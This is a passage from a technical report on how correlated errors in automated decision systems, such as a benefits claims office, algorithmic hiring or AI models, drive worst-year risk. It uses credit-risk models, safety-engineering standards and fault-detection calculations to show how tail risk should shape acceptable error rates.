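Belgaid's main example has 10,000 farms and s = 0.25. The common part is a quarter of each farm's squared error, but it accounts for more than 99.9% of the wider cost because it contributes 0.25r and the farm-specific part contributes 0.000075r.

Giving different models to different farms reduces this harm, though some farms then get less accurate advice. Belgaid took published accuracy figures for nine types of model on five Moroccan cereal systems, allowed the average squared error to rise by up to 10%, and calculated the best mix of the three most accurate models for each system. Total modelled loss fell by 11% to 42%, with an average of 19%. Belgaid assumed both the common share and the weight of the wider harm, so these figures illustrate the mechanism rather than estimate real harvests or pollution. The reduction also depends on the models making different errors.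 It was only 1% to 16% when the correlation between the models' common errors was 0.5, and almost zero when the correlation was 0.95 or above.

Errors in a claims office do not cancel, because wrongly paying one person does not help another who was wrongly refused. But the harm could still grow with the square of the number of errors, N, as in the queue example. The expected value of N² is the square of the average plus the square of the standard deviation, which is about 1 million for system A and about 100 million for system B. B would then do about 100 times as much harm.

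### When many institutions use one algorithm

Harm can also grow when errors repeatedly affect the same people, as Robodebt's errors affected people with irregular earnings. A person can often recover from losing one payment but not from losing ten.

The same problem could arise when a person applies to several institutions that all use one algorithm, a situation known as algorithmic monoculture. Critics claim that it leads institutions to make worse choices overall and, separately, that it causes more people to be rejected by every institution they apply to.

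Kleinberg and Raghavan's two-firm model supports the first claim. The firms hire one person each, in random order. If the firm that hires second makes its own ranking instead of sharing its rival's, it gets its first choice whenever the two rankings disagree about the best candidate. Under the model's conditions, that person is better on average than the runner-up on a shared list. An independent ranking is therefore worth having even if it is no more accurate than the shared one.

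Suppose the shared algorithm improves until its extra accuracy just makes up for the lost independence. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm then does equally well with the algorithm or with its own human evaluators. But both firms would do better if both used human evaluators, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. If the algorithm then gets very slightly better, each firm strictly prefers it whatever its rival does, even though both would still do better with human evaluators.

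The loss in their examples is small. It is about 4% in an example with three candidates. In another, with three firms, the average quality of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. It proves that the best possible total is at most twice what firms achieve when each chooses for itself. This bound is only modest reassurance because it still allows the loss of half the possible benefit.

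Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute the second claim. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) The worry is that if every firm uses the same algorithm, someone rejected by one firm will be rejected by all of them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the person the first firm hires leaves the pool, so that firm's runner-up is at the top of the next firm's list. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs and firms fill them all, ten go without whether or not the firms share an algorithm. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) likewise treats the number of successful applicants as fixed.

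A critic could answer that a shared algorithm is more likely to exclude an entire group, since one algorithm is more likely to be biased against the group than 90 are to have the same bias. Hedden and Raghavan point out that people can miss out without being at the bottom of any list. Someone whom all 90 firms rank second gets no job if each firm has a different first choice. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. The result depends on the assumptions about bias. If every available algorithm puts some group last, sharing one is riskier, but if none does, sharing one guarantees that no group misses out entirely. Hedden and Raghavan also expect a decent algorithm to respond to new experience and qualifications, so the same people need not miss out every year.

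They are more persuaded by the objection that a single algorithm wastes information. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared one estimate of the same quality. Firms that shared the average of all the estimates did best, though collecting every firm's judgement might cost too much in practice.

Hiring records show more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics, using games that applicants played online. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation from the vendor's software for any of them. In a simulation of people applying more widely, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection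 everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

These results concern screening, not the final choice, so they are compatible with Hedden and Raghavan's argument. The software recommended everyone who scored above 0.5, so the number of recommendations was not fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms let more people through under a fixed threshold like this one, but reply that passing the screening is often of little value to someone who still doesn't get the job.

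It is also unclear how many of the repeated rejections were errors, because some applicants may have suited none of the ten jobs. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Repeated rejections were about as common as independence would predict, but the researchers had deliberately made the applicants about equally appealing, which removed one ordinary reason for several employers to reject the same person. However, when pymetrics ran 939 real applicants through 495 of its models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant, so few people can have been unsuitable for every job.

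Hedden and Raghavan's defence does not apply to a claims office because it depends on a fixed number of places, so that rejecting one person leaves a place for another. They leave medicine and criminal justice for later work. When an office wrongly refuses a benefit, nobody else receives it instead. If several agencies used the same model, they could all refuse the same eligible person, and the number of people excluded would rise.

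*Monoculture Robust Learning* describes one way this could happen, in which the shared training data contain nobody from a small group. Suppose the group is one person in 10,000 and the agencies train their models on the same 10,000 cases. There is a 37% chance that none of those cases comes from the group, in which case every model may fail the same people. With 70,000 cases, the chance falls below 0.1%.

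### A limit of 2,000 errors

From here on, the calculations allow the claims office to make more than 2,000 wrong decisions in at most one year in 1,000. This means that its 99.9% point, the yearly number of wrong decisions it exceeds in only one year in 1,000, must be no higher than 2,000. System A easily meets this limit, with a 99.9% point of about 1,100. System B fails because it exceeds 2,000 wrong decisions ten times as often as allowed.

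2,000 is the yearly capacity of the appeals team in the example. Choosing the frequency takes more judgement, but one year in 1,000 is close to the one in 982 at which B's expected cost fell to A's.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses a limit of the same form for industrial accidents. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the accident is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE argues that weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk, but society considers some consequences too extreme to accept, however unlikely. The figure comes from a political decision about industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE calls its limits guidelines, and its *Guidance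 on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, says its policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk, meaning the risk of many casualties at once.

Other regulators set a line instead of a single point. The TU Delft textbook chapter *Safety Standards* defines the line by the allowed yearly probability of at least one death (C) and a slope (α), and the yearly probability of N or more deaths must stay below C/N^α. According to *Flood risk evaluation*, the Dutch rule for industrial installations has C = 0.001 and α = 2, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times less likely. The rule allows an accident with 50 or more deaths once in 2.5 million years, making it 500 times stricter than HSE's figure. The two rules may not cover exactly the same things, but such a large difference suggests that the choice is mostly political.

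A line would also fix a weakness in the office's limit, which treats 2,001 errors the same as 1,000,000. With a slope of 2, the office would be allowed more than 20,000 errors in at most one year in 100,000, though it would struggle to show that it met this standard. Neither rule covers repeated harm to the same people, so the office has to track that separately.

People who answer to the public for the harm should choose the limit. For a public benefits office, that means a minister or the legislature, after hearing from claimants and the appeals body. The office can supply figures on its capacity and costs. A contractor should not choose the limit, because bankruptcy would spare it most of the loss. Nor should managers whose success depends on savings, as it did in Robodebt.

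A lower limit makes sense if the appeals team is smaller or the errors are more serious, such as false accusations of fraud. The number of similar offices also matters, because if 100 of them each only just met the limit, one would exceed it about every ten years on average. A higher limit makes sense if the office can reverse a whole batch of decisions before anyone loses money, or can quickly bring in trained staff. A limit can also be too strict. HSE warns that fixed limits can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases at disproportionate expense. An office that kept a slow manual process to meet its limit would also make every claimant wait longer for a correct decision.

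## Calculating the allowed error rate when errors are correlated

The office is allowed to exceed 2,000 wrong decisions in at most one year in 1,000. If its errors are independent, it can meet this limit with an average error rate almost twice the present 0.1%. If the errors share even a fairly weak influence, the average rate may have to fall to a tenth or a fiftieth of its present level.

### If errors are independent

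If errors are independent, the yearly total averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32. The total is close to normally distributed, and a normal variable has a 0.1% chance of being more than 3.09 standard deviations above its average. The 99.9th percentile is therefore 1,000 + 3.09 × 32, or about 1,100 errors.

The same reasoning gives the highest average number of errors, m, that meets the limit. Because errors are rare, the standard deviation is close to √m, so the office needs m + 3.09√m to equal 2,000. That makes m about 1,866, since √1,866 is about 43.2 and 3.09 × 43.2 is about 134. Out of a million claims, this is an average error rate of 0.187%.

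A larger office could run even closer to its limit, because chance variation shrinks relative to the total as the number of independent cases grows. With ten times the claims and a limit of 20,000, the allowed average error rate would be 0.196%. The office would lose most of this advantage if its errors were correlated.

### The one-factor model

The standard model of a shared influence comes from lending. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, considers a lender that wants enough capital to cover its losses in all but about one year in 1,000. Each loan has a small chance of default, but a weak economy raises that chance for all of them. Bank regulators later based capital rules on Vasicek's result. The office's problem has the same form, with wrong decisions in place of defaults.

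Give every claim a score, and count the decision as wrong if the score falls below a threshold. For a loan, the score represents the value of the borrower's assets and the threshold is what the borrower owes. For a claim, the score could represent how well the system's rules and data suit the case. The score of claim i has two parts:

Xᵢ = √ρ × Y + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ.

Y, the common factor, has one value for the whole year and could reflect a change in the law or an unusual mix of claimants. Zᵢ affects only claim i. Y and all the Zs are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The square roots keep the standard deviation of each score at 1 and make the correlation between any two scores equal to ρ, the factor correlation. When ρ is 0.1, the common factor accounts for a tenth of each score's variance.

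Vasicek writes N(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and N⁻¹ for its inverse. A score must fall below the threshold with probability p, the average error rate, so the threshold is N⁻¹(p). When p is 0.1%, the threshold is −3.09.

Now suppose that Y has the value y this year. A decision is wrong if Zᵢ is low enough to bring the whole score below the threshold, and this happens with probability

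p(y) = N[(N⁻¹(p) − √ρ × y) / √(1 − ρ)].

A low y raises the error rate for every claim at once. Given y, the errors are independent, so the share of wrong decisions stays close to p(y) when there are many claims. Bansal, Goud and Majumdar (2026) give a short proof in *A stochastic correlation extension of the Vasicek credit risk model*, showing that the variance of that share, given y, is at most 1/(4n) for n equal cases. For a million claims, the standard deviation of the total number of errors given y is then at most 500, and it is about 113 in a year when 1.3% of decisions are wrong. Almost all the uncertainty about the total therefore comes from Y.

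With an average error rate of 0.1% and ρ = 0.1, the formula gives these totals:

| Common factor (y) | Share of years at least this bad | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | about 560 |
| −1 | 16% | about 1,730 |
| −2 | 2.3% | about 4,790 |
| −3.09 | 0.1% | about 12,960 |

The office averages 1,000 errors a year, but in half of all years it makes fewer than 560. A few bad years raise the average. In about one year in eight, the office makes more than 2,000 errors.

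### The allowed error rate

The last row of the table is the 99.9% point. Because the error rate rises as y falls, the year that is worse than 999 out of 1,000 is the one with y = −3.09. Putting this into the formula gives

99.9% point = n × N[(N⁻¹(p) + 3.09√ρ) / √(1 − ρ)].

For p = 0.1% and ρ = 0.1, the expression in square brackets equals (−3.0902 + 0.3162 × 3.0902) / 0.9487 = −2.227. A standard normal variable is below this value with probability 1.296%, which corresponds to 12,960 claims in a million. For ρ = 0.3, the expression equals (−3.0902 + 0.5477 × 3.0902) / 0.8367 = −1.6705, and the probability is 4.74%, or 47,400 claims in a million.

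To find the allowed average, set the 99.9% point to 2,000 errors, or 0.2% of claims, and solve for p. Since N⁻¹(0.002) is −2.878,

p = N[−2.878√(1 − ρ) − 3.09√ρ].

For ρ = 0.1, the allowed error rate is N(−3.708), or 0.0105%, which is an average of 105 errors a year for the office. For ρ = 0.3, it is N(−4.101), or 0.0021%, which is an average of 21 errors a year. If the errors were independent, the office could average 1,866 a year.

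| Factor correlation (ρ) | 99.9% point if the average is 0.1% | Highest average that meets the limit | Times stricter than under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 | 0.187% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2,590 | 0.076% | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 6,920 | 0.024% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 12,960 | 0.0105% | 18 |
| 0.2 | 28,100 | 0.0038% | 49 |
| 0.3 | 47,400 | 0.0021% | 91 |

An average error rate of 0.1% meets the limit only if ρ is below about 0.005. The office needs roughly four nines of reliability at ρ = 0.1 and closer to five at ρ = 0.3.

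Lowering the average error rate reduces errors in a bad year less than proportionally. At ρ = 0.1, the office has to cut its average error rate by a factor of 9.6 to cut its 99.9% point by a factor of 6.5. Reducing the correlation can work just as well. Starting from p = 0.1% and ρ = 0.1, halving the average error rate lowers the 99.9% point to about 7,380, while halving ρ lowers it to 6,920. An office that finds further gains in accuracy expensive might therefore do better to make its decisions depend less on one rule or data source.

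### Comparison with a normal distribution

Vasicek calculated how far the distribution of the yearly total differs from a normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation. The figures below are the number of standard deviations by which each point lies above the average.

| Average rate | ρ | 90% point | 99% point | 99.9% point | 99.99% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 1.19 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |
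| 1% | 0.4 | 0.55 | 4.5 | 11.0 | 18.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.98 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 0.12 | 3.2 | 13.2 | 31.8 |
| Normal distribution | | 1.28 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

The third row matches the claims office with ρ = 0.1. Its yearly total has a standard deviation of about 1,354, so the 99.9% point is roughly 1,000 + 8.8 × 1,354, or 12,900. This agrees with the direct calculation. For a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, the 99.9% point would be about 5,200.

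At the 90% point, assuming a normal distribution causes an error in the opposite direction. In all four of Vasicek's cases, this point is closer to the average than it would be under a normal distribution. An office that checked the normal assumption against ten years of records could therefore conclude that the assumption was too cautious.

### How small the correlation between errors is

A factor correlation of 0.1 sounds modest, and the resulting correlation between individual errors is far smaller. Two decisions are both wrong if both scores fall below −3.09. When ρ = 0.1, the probability of this is 2.83 in a million, compared with one in a million under independence. The formula for the error correlation then gives

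φ = (0.00000283 − 0.00000100) / (0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0018.

If one claim is wrong, the chance that another claim from the same year is also wrong rises from 0.1% to 0.28%. An auditor comparing pairs of claims would be very unlikely to notice this increase. Even at ρ = 0.3, φ is only 0.014.

The two correlations differ so much because errors are rare. A slight shift in all the scores changes very few decisions, so most of what the scores have in common never appears in the record of right and wrong answers. Treating a φ of 0.002 as zero would make the target 18 times too loose. Using 0.002 as ρ in the one-factor formula would also make it far too loose.

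### The effective number of independent cases

Such a small correlation matters because a million claims contain about 500 billion pairs. For n decisions with error correlation φ, the variance of the yearly total is

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)φ].

The first part is the variance if errors were independent. The factor in square brackets, which survey statisticians call the design effect, is about 1,837 for the claims office at ρ = 0.1. It multiplies the standard deviation by the square root of 1,837, raising it from 32 to 1,354.

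Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective number of independent cases, n / [1 + (n − 1)φ]. For large n, this approaches 1/φ, which is about 540 here. The office decides a million claims, but its yearly error share varies as much as if it had decided about 540 independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, the effective number falls to 72.

Researchers use the same formula for AI models that judge the same item. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven models, asking each model about every item ten times. On the part of the test material with about equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to the error records of a panel of nine AI judges. Both papers study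 repeated judgments of the same item, so the formula also applies to errors across different claims, but the correlations they report do not.

Deciding more claims hardly raises the effective number. Ten million claims with the same φ would still be worth only about 540 independent ones. *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk* (Frey and McNeil, 2003) proves the corresponding result for the tail. In a large portfolio with one common factor, the 99.9th percentile grows in proportion to the number of cases, so adding cases brings no further benefit from averaging. At ρ = 0.1, the office's worst year in 1,000 has 13 times the average number of errors, whether it decides one million claims or ten million.

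*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) simulates this effect for AI agents that handle customer accounts. A single agent needs reserves of $2,245 to cover its recoverable financial losses at the 99th percentile. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each needs $153, but if all 256 share one underlying model, each needs $782. The parameters are illustrative, so only the pattern matters. Nagaraj and Lee's claim that the shared fleet earns essentially no credit for diversification seems too strong, since each of its agents needs about a third of the reserves a single agent would. However, adding more agents that share the model cannot reduce the reserves per agent much below that level.

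The effective number describes the spread of the yearly total but is a poor guide to its extremes. Suppose the office made 545 independent decisions, each covering about 1,835 claims and each with a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The 99.9% point of the yearly total would be four wrong decisions, or about 7,300 claims. The one-factor model has the same average and standard deviation, but its 99.9% point is 12,960 claims.

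### Whether one factor is enough

Real offices have several common influences, and their strength can change. Vasicek simulated a bank's portfolio of 479 loans and found that his one-factor formula fitted the tail of the losses reasonably well, even with 14 common factors and loans of very different sizes.

Glasserman (2003), in *Tail Approximations for Portfolio Credit Risk*, also found that the method fit very well for a simulated portfolio with ten factors of similar importance, but he constructed another portfolio for which it fails. Of its 1,000 loans, 150 have a 5% chance of default and depend on one factor. The other 850 have a 0.1% chance and depend on a second, unrelated factor. Losses below 150 come almost entirely from the first group, so a one-factor model fitted near that level leaves out the second group's risk and understates the largest losses. Glasserman designed the example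 to be difficult rather than realistic. A claims office could still resemble it if a small, error-prone type of claim produced most of its ordinary mistakes while a rarer problem could affect all the other claims, and a correlation estimated from ordinary years would then be wrong for the worst years.

Uncertainty about ρ makes extreme years more likely. Bansal and colleagues note that correlations between loans tend to rise in bad times, and that mixing several possible correlations typically thickens the tail. If the office thinks ρ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the 99.9% point is about 21,900, compared with 12,960 if ρ is fixed at the average of 0.1. Using the average understates the risk because all the extreme years come from the possibility that ρ is 0.2.

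There is also some evidence that the model suits AI errors. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, fitted versions of it to 174,384 votes by 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. They then predicted how serious the mistakes of various committees would be on new items. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, assuming independence scored 0.84, a one-factor model scored 0.91, and a model with a separate correlation for each pair of language models scored 0.97. The one-factor model therefore improved on independence by about half as much as the model with separate correlations did.

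Li and Hai estimate an average factor correlation of about 0.6 between models from different families. That figure describes different models judging the same case, whereas ρ describes one system deciding different cases, so it can't be used as the value of ρ for the claims office. The values of 0.1 and 0.3 used here are illustrative. An office would have to estimate its own ρ, which a later section discusses.

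### When one fault causes the bad year

The one-factor model assumes that error rates rise and fall smoothly with conditions. Software often behaves differently, because a defect is either present or absent. HMRC's travel data, for instance, did not gradually become less suitable. In such cases, it is simpler to model the shared fault directly.

Suppose that each year there is a probability q that a fault is active all year and makes a share f of decisions wrong. If f is 10%, the fault causes 100,000 errors, 50 times the limit. The office fails in any year the fault is active, so q must be no more than one in 1,000. System B has this fault once in 100 years, so it does not meet this requirement.

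The same maximum frequency applies to a 1% fault and a 50% fault, because any fault that makes more than about 0.2% of decisions wrong for a whole year takes the office over 2,000 errors. A sloping limit like the Dutch safety rule would set a different maximum for each.

The average error rate is almost irrelevant here. A 10% fault that occurs once in 1,000 years adds only 0.01% to the average. Consider two offices:

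- One has a 10% fault once in 500 years and makes no other errors. Its average error rate is 0.02%, and it fails the limit.
- The other has the same fault once in 2,000 years and otherwise makes independent errors at a rate of 0.18%. Its average is about 0.185%, and it meets the limit.

The second office makes nine times as many errors on average. Whether it is better overall depends on how much harm ordinary errors do, which the limit on bad years does not cover.

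The allowed frequency covers all large faults together. If ten different faults could each take the office over the limit, and they are equally likely and independent, each must occur less than once in about 10,000 years. If the office installs a new version every month, the chance that any given update introduces such a fault must be below about one in 12,000, or about one in 52,000 with weekly updates. These figures apply if updates are the only source of large faults and nobody removes the fault in time. A 10% fault causes 400 wrong decisions per working day, so it uses up the whole allowance of 2,000 in five working days.

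### Same average and correlation, different tails

An office might hope that it could measure its average error rate and its error correlation and read the target from a table. The shared-fault model shows why this does not work. If a fault is the only source of error, the error correlation is

φ = (f − p) / (1 − p),

which is very close to f when errors are rare. A 10% fault gives a φ of about 0.1 whether it occurs once in 100 years or once in 1,000, although only the second frequency is acceptable.

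The tails can differ even when the averages are also equal. The four systems below each average 1,000 errors a year, with an error correlation of 0.0018 and a standard deviation of about 1,350. In three of them, a shared fault adds errors to a steady level of independent errors, which is zero in the first case.

| System | Errors without the fault | Errors with the fault | Years above 2,000 errors | 99.9% point |
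|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in 35% of years | 0 | about 2,830 | 1 in 3 | about 3,000 |
| One-factor model, ρ = 0.1 | varies smoothly | varies smoothly | 1 in 8 | about 12,960 |
| Fault in 0.11% of years | about 955 | about 41,800 | 1 in 900 | about 41,500 |
| Fault in 0.09% of years | about 960 | about 46,100 | 1 in 1,100 | about 1,080 |

Only the last system meets the limit, even though it has the most errors in a bad year of the three systems with a fault. The last two systems are nearly identical, but the fault occurs slightly more often than one year in 1,000 in the first of them and slightly less often in the second. This difference moves the 99.9% point from 41,500 to 1,080. An office that suspects a large, rare fault should therefore consider how many errors the fault would cause as well as the 99.9% point.

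Babbs and Johnson (1999), in *Severe loss probabilities in portfolio credit risk models*, calculate how much the chance of many defaults can vary when only the average default rate and the correlation between defaults are known. Their example has 1,000 loans, each with a 5% chance of default and a correlation of 7.66% between defaults. Three standard credit models put the chance of 500 or more defaults between 0.04% and 0.11%. The average and correlation alone allow anything from zero to 1.5%, even if the loans default independently once the year's default rate is known. Babbs and Johnson prove that the extremes occur when the default rate has only two possible values, as in the shared-fault model.

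Frey and McNeil reach a more reassuring conclusion after comparing four models in which the default rate varies smoothly, with the same average and the same correlation between defaults. The models gave similar results up to about the 99% point, and Frey and McNeil consider the choice between them minor in practice. The claims office example partly supports this view. Replacing the one-factor model with a beta distribution, another common smooth model, lowers the 99.9% point from 12,960 to about 10,200, a much smaller change than those in the table.

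The disagreement is mostly about which distributions are realistic. Babbs and Johnson themselves call a default rate with only a few possible values pathological, since an economy can be in many states between boom and slump. For software, two values are plausible, because an update either contains the defect or does not. Frey and McNeil's reassurance therefore applies best to gradual influences, such as a changing mix of claimants, and only if the office has estimated the error correlation well. They also warn that knowing the factor correlation is not enough, because there can be many more joint failures at the same factor correlation if the scores follow a t distribution, which makes extreme scores more likely to occur together.

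An office that faces both gradual influences and sudden faults can divide the allowed frequency between them. If it reserves half for large faults, they must occur less than once in 2,000 years, and its other errors may total more than 2,000 in at most one year in 2,000. If those other errors follow the one-factor model with ρ = 0.1, their average rate must be no more than 0.0081%, compared with 0.0105% without large faults. Showing that a large fault occurs less than once in 2,000 years is likely to be much harder than achieving this fairly small reduction in the error rate.

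## Calculating the effect of errors nobody notices

Even with a 10% fault, the office can meet its limit of 2,000 errors if it finds and stops the fault within five working days. The time this takes depends mainly on the detection probability (c), the chance that someone recognises a wrong decision and reports it.

### Scattered errors

If errors are independent and the office corrects every one it hears about, the share of decisions that stay wrong is

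p(1 − c).

With an average error rate of 0.1% and c = 10%, the office corrects 100 of its 1,000 errors a year and 900 remain. With c = 90%, only 100 remain. If the error rate were ten times higher, an office with c = 90% would leave 1,000 errors uncorrected, as many as if it had kept the 0.1% rate and found none of its errors.

The office only sees the errors that people report, which are a share pc of its decisions. It would receive 100 reports a year if it made 1,000 errors and c was 10%, but also if it made 10,000 and c was 1%. A fall in reports could mean that the system has improved, or that the office's letters have become harder to understand and fewer claimants realise they could object. Detection also varies with the type of error. Someone wrongly refused a benefit has a strong reason to complain, while someone paid too much has almost none.

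### How many errors come before the alarm

A single report does not reveal a shared fault. Suppose the office investigates once it has k reports of similar errors. Each wrong decision leads to a report with probability c, so the office makes k/c wrong decisions on average before the alarm. It makes more during the response time (τ), the time between the alarm and the moment it stops or corrects the system. If it decides V claims a day and the fault makes a share f of them wrong, the total is

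k/c + V × f × τ.

With k = 50, the alarm goes off after 500 wrong decisions if the detection probability is 10%, and after 50,000 if it is 0.1%. A fault that makes 10% of decisions wrong, or 400 a day, reaches 500 in just over one working day and 50,000 in 125 working days, or half a year.

The fault share affects only the second part of the formula. When c is 10%, a 1% fault also causes 500 errors before the alarm, but takes ten times as long. If the office then needs five days to respond, the 10% fault causes another 2,000 errors and the 1% fault another 200. To keep the 10% fault within 2,000 errors in total, the office would have to respond in less than four days. If c is below 2.5%, the fault causes more than 2,000 errors before the alarm, so even an instant response would be too late.

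The formula assumes that people report errors immediately, but a claimant first has to receive a letter, understand it and find out how to object. If reports arrive d days after the decisions, the alarm sounds d days later and the fault makes another V × f × d decisions wrong. For a 10% fault, a reporting delay of 20 working days adds 8,000 errors to the 500 in the original calculation.

### Why weak faults can do more harm

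People also complain when nothing is wrong with the system. Suppose the office receives b such reports a day, and that they arrive independently. Over T days it expects bT of them, with a standard deviation of √(bT). A fault adds V × f × c × T reports. If the office sounds the alarm when the excess reaches z standard deviations, the alarm comes when V × f × c × T = z√(bT), which gives

T = z²b / (V × f × c)².

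The table shows the results for b = 10, z = 4 and c = 1%.

| Fault share | Wrong decisions per day | Extra reports per day | Working days to alarm | Wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 8 | 2.5 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 400 | 4 | 10 | 4,000 |
| 5% | 200 | 2 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 2% | 80 | 0.8 | 250 | 20,000 |
| 1% | 40 | 0.4 | 1,000 | 40,000 |

A fault that is a tenth as strong causes a tenth as many errors a day but takes 100 times as long to find, so it causes ten times as many errors in total. The 2% fault, which stays hidden for exactly a year, causes the most errors in a single year. The 1% fault causes 10,000 errors a year for four years.

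The original reason for the limit of 2,000 was to keep the appeals queue from growing too long, and errors that nobody reports do not add to that queue. But the claimants go without their money until the office finds the fault, and the office then has to correct all 40,000 cases at once.

Raising c helps a great deal, because the number of errors before the alarm falls with the square of c. With c = 10%, no fault would cause more than 2,000 errors in a year before the alarm. At that value, the formula gives unrealistically short times for large faults, and k/c is the better guide. If complaints grow in proportion to claims, a larger office finds a fault sooner but makes errors faster, so the total number of errors before the alarm stays the same.

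Cleverer analysis of the same daily counts would hardly help. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which is about spotting the point where a model's answer goes wrong, sets out a classical lower limit on delay. If a rule gives a false alarm every γ days on average, its expected delay in the worst case is at least about

ln γ / D,

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence each day's data provide. For independent complaints, D = (b + s) ln((b + s)/b) − s, where s is the number of extra reports a day. If the office accepts one false alarm in 12 years, the limit is about 11 days for the 10% fault and 1,013 days for the 1% fault, very close to the figures in the table. Accepting a false alarm every year would shorten these delays by only about 30%. Real complaints also vary more than independent ones, for instance after news coverage, so real delays would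 be longer. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) likewise notes that average delays are large for faint changes.

The office can detect a fault much sooner if its errors form a visible cluster. Suppose the 1% fault affects all claims with a payslip from one payroll company, and only those. If the office sorts complaints by payroll company, it compares the fault's 0.4 reports a day with a background of 0.1 a day instead of 10. The minimum delay falls from 1,013 days to 20, or to 31 if the office watches 100 groups and still accepts only one false alarm in 12 years. The fault causes about 1,250 errors in 31 days, compared with about 40,000 in 1,013 days. Scattered errors do not stand out in any group, so someone has to find them one at a time.

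The AI company Anthropic has had trouble with both weak faults and mixed symptoms. Its *Model output quality* (2025) describes a bug that affected a small percentage of requests to one model from 5 August, and more from 29 August. The bug lasted 24 days while it was weak and about a week after it grew, until the company fixed it on 4 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour. The bug's growth may not be the only reason it was then fixed faster, since two other bugs overlapped with it and the mixed symptoms made any single cause hard to identify.

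Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's coding tool that affected different users at different times in spring 2026. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish users' reports of problems from normal variation in feedback. One change contained a bug that made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning. The bug got through code reviews and several types of automated test, and lasted 15 days. Another change, an instruction to keep answers short, passed weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic credits users' reports with allowing it to find and fix the problems.

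### Hidden failures in safety engineering

An emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant may go unused for years, so it can break without anyone noticing. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, therefore distinguishes detected from undetected dangerous failures. Automatic self-tests reveal detected failures soon after they occur, while undetected failures stay hidden until a scheduled test or a real emergency.

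Vatn (2022), in *TPK4120*, a set of lecture notes, derives the chance that a safeguard is already broken when someone needs it. If undetected failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance that the device has failed by time t after its last test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This chance rises steadily from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, where T is now the time between tests. The average is

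λT/2.

If an alarm silently fails once in ten years on average and the office tests it once a year, the alarm has a 5% chance of being broken when a fault begins. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%.

Undetected failures can account for most of the risk even when they are less common than detected ones. In an example from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a pressure sensor has eight detected and five undetected dangerous failures per 10 million hours. With yearly tests and eight-hour repairs, the undetected failures cause about 340 times as much downtime, because each one lasts half a year on average.

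Tests can also miss failures. The Association gives the example of a valve test that does not check for internal leaks, which account for 15% of the valve's failures. The test can reveal only the other 85%, and leaks remain until someone restores the equipment to as-new condition. When the Association allowed for imperfect tests throughout its example system, the factor by which the system reduces risk fell from 717 to 295. A claims office would have a similar gap if it tested its complaints alarm every month but never checked whether claimants received their letters.

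The same reasoning applies to faults in the claims system itself. If a fault can begin at any time and only regular audits would find it, it lasts half the audit interval on average. With quarterly audits, a 10% fault would cause about 12,500 wrong decisions on average. To be sure of catching it before it caused more than 2,000, the office would have to audit every five working days.

### Processors that give wrong results without any signal

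In 2021, engineers at Google and Facebook (now Meta) reported that some processors give wrong results without visibly failing. Software engineers generally assume that this doesn't happen. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) describes the problem in individual cores, the units of a processor that carry out calculations.

*Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a blog post, quotes both companies' studies at length. Google discovered the problem after a correct and apparently harmless change to a software library made its servers use some rare instructions more often, and a few machines repeatedly got them wrong. The defects had done little harm before because so little work used those instructions. Google found a few defective cores per several thousand machines. One of them made a mistake in encryption that it also reversed when decrypting, so a file it encrypted looked fine when decrypted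 on the same core but was gibberish when decrypted on any other.

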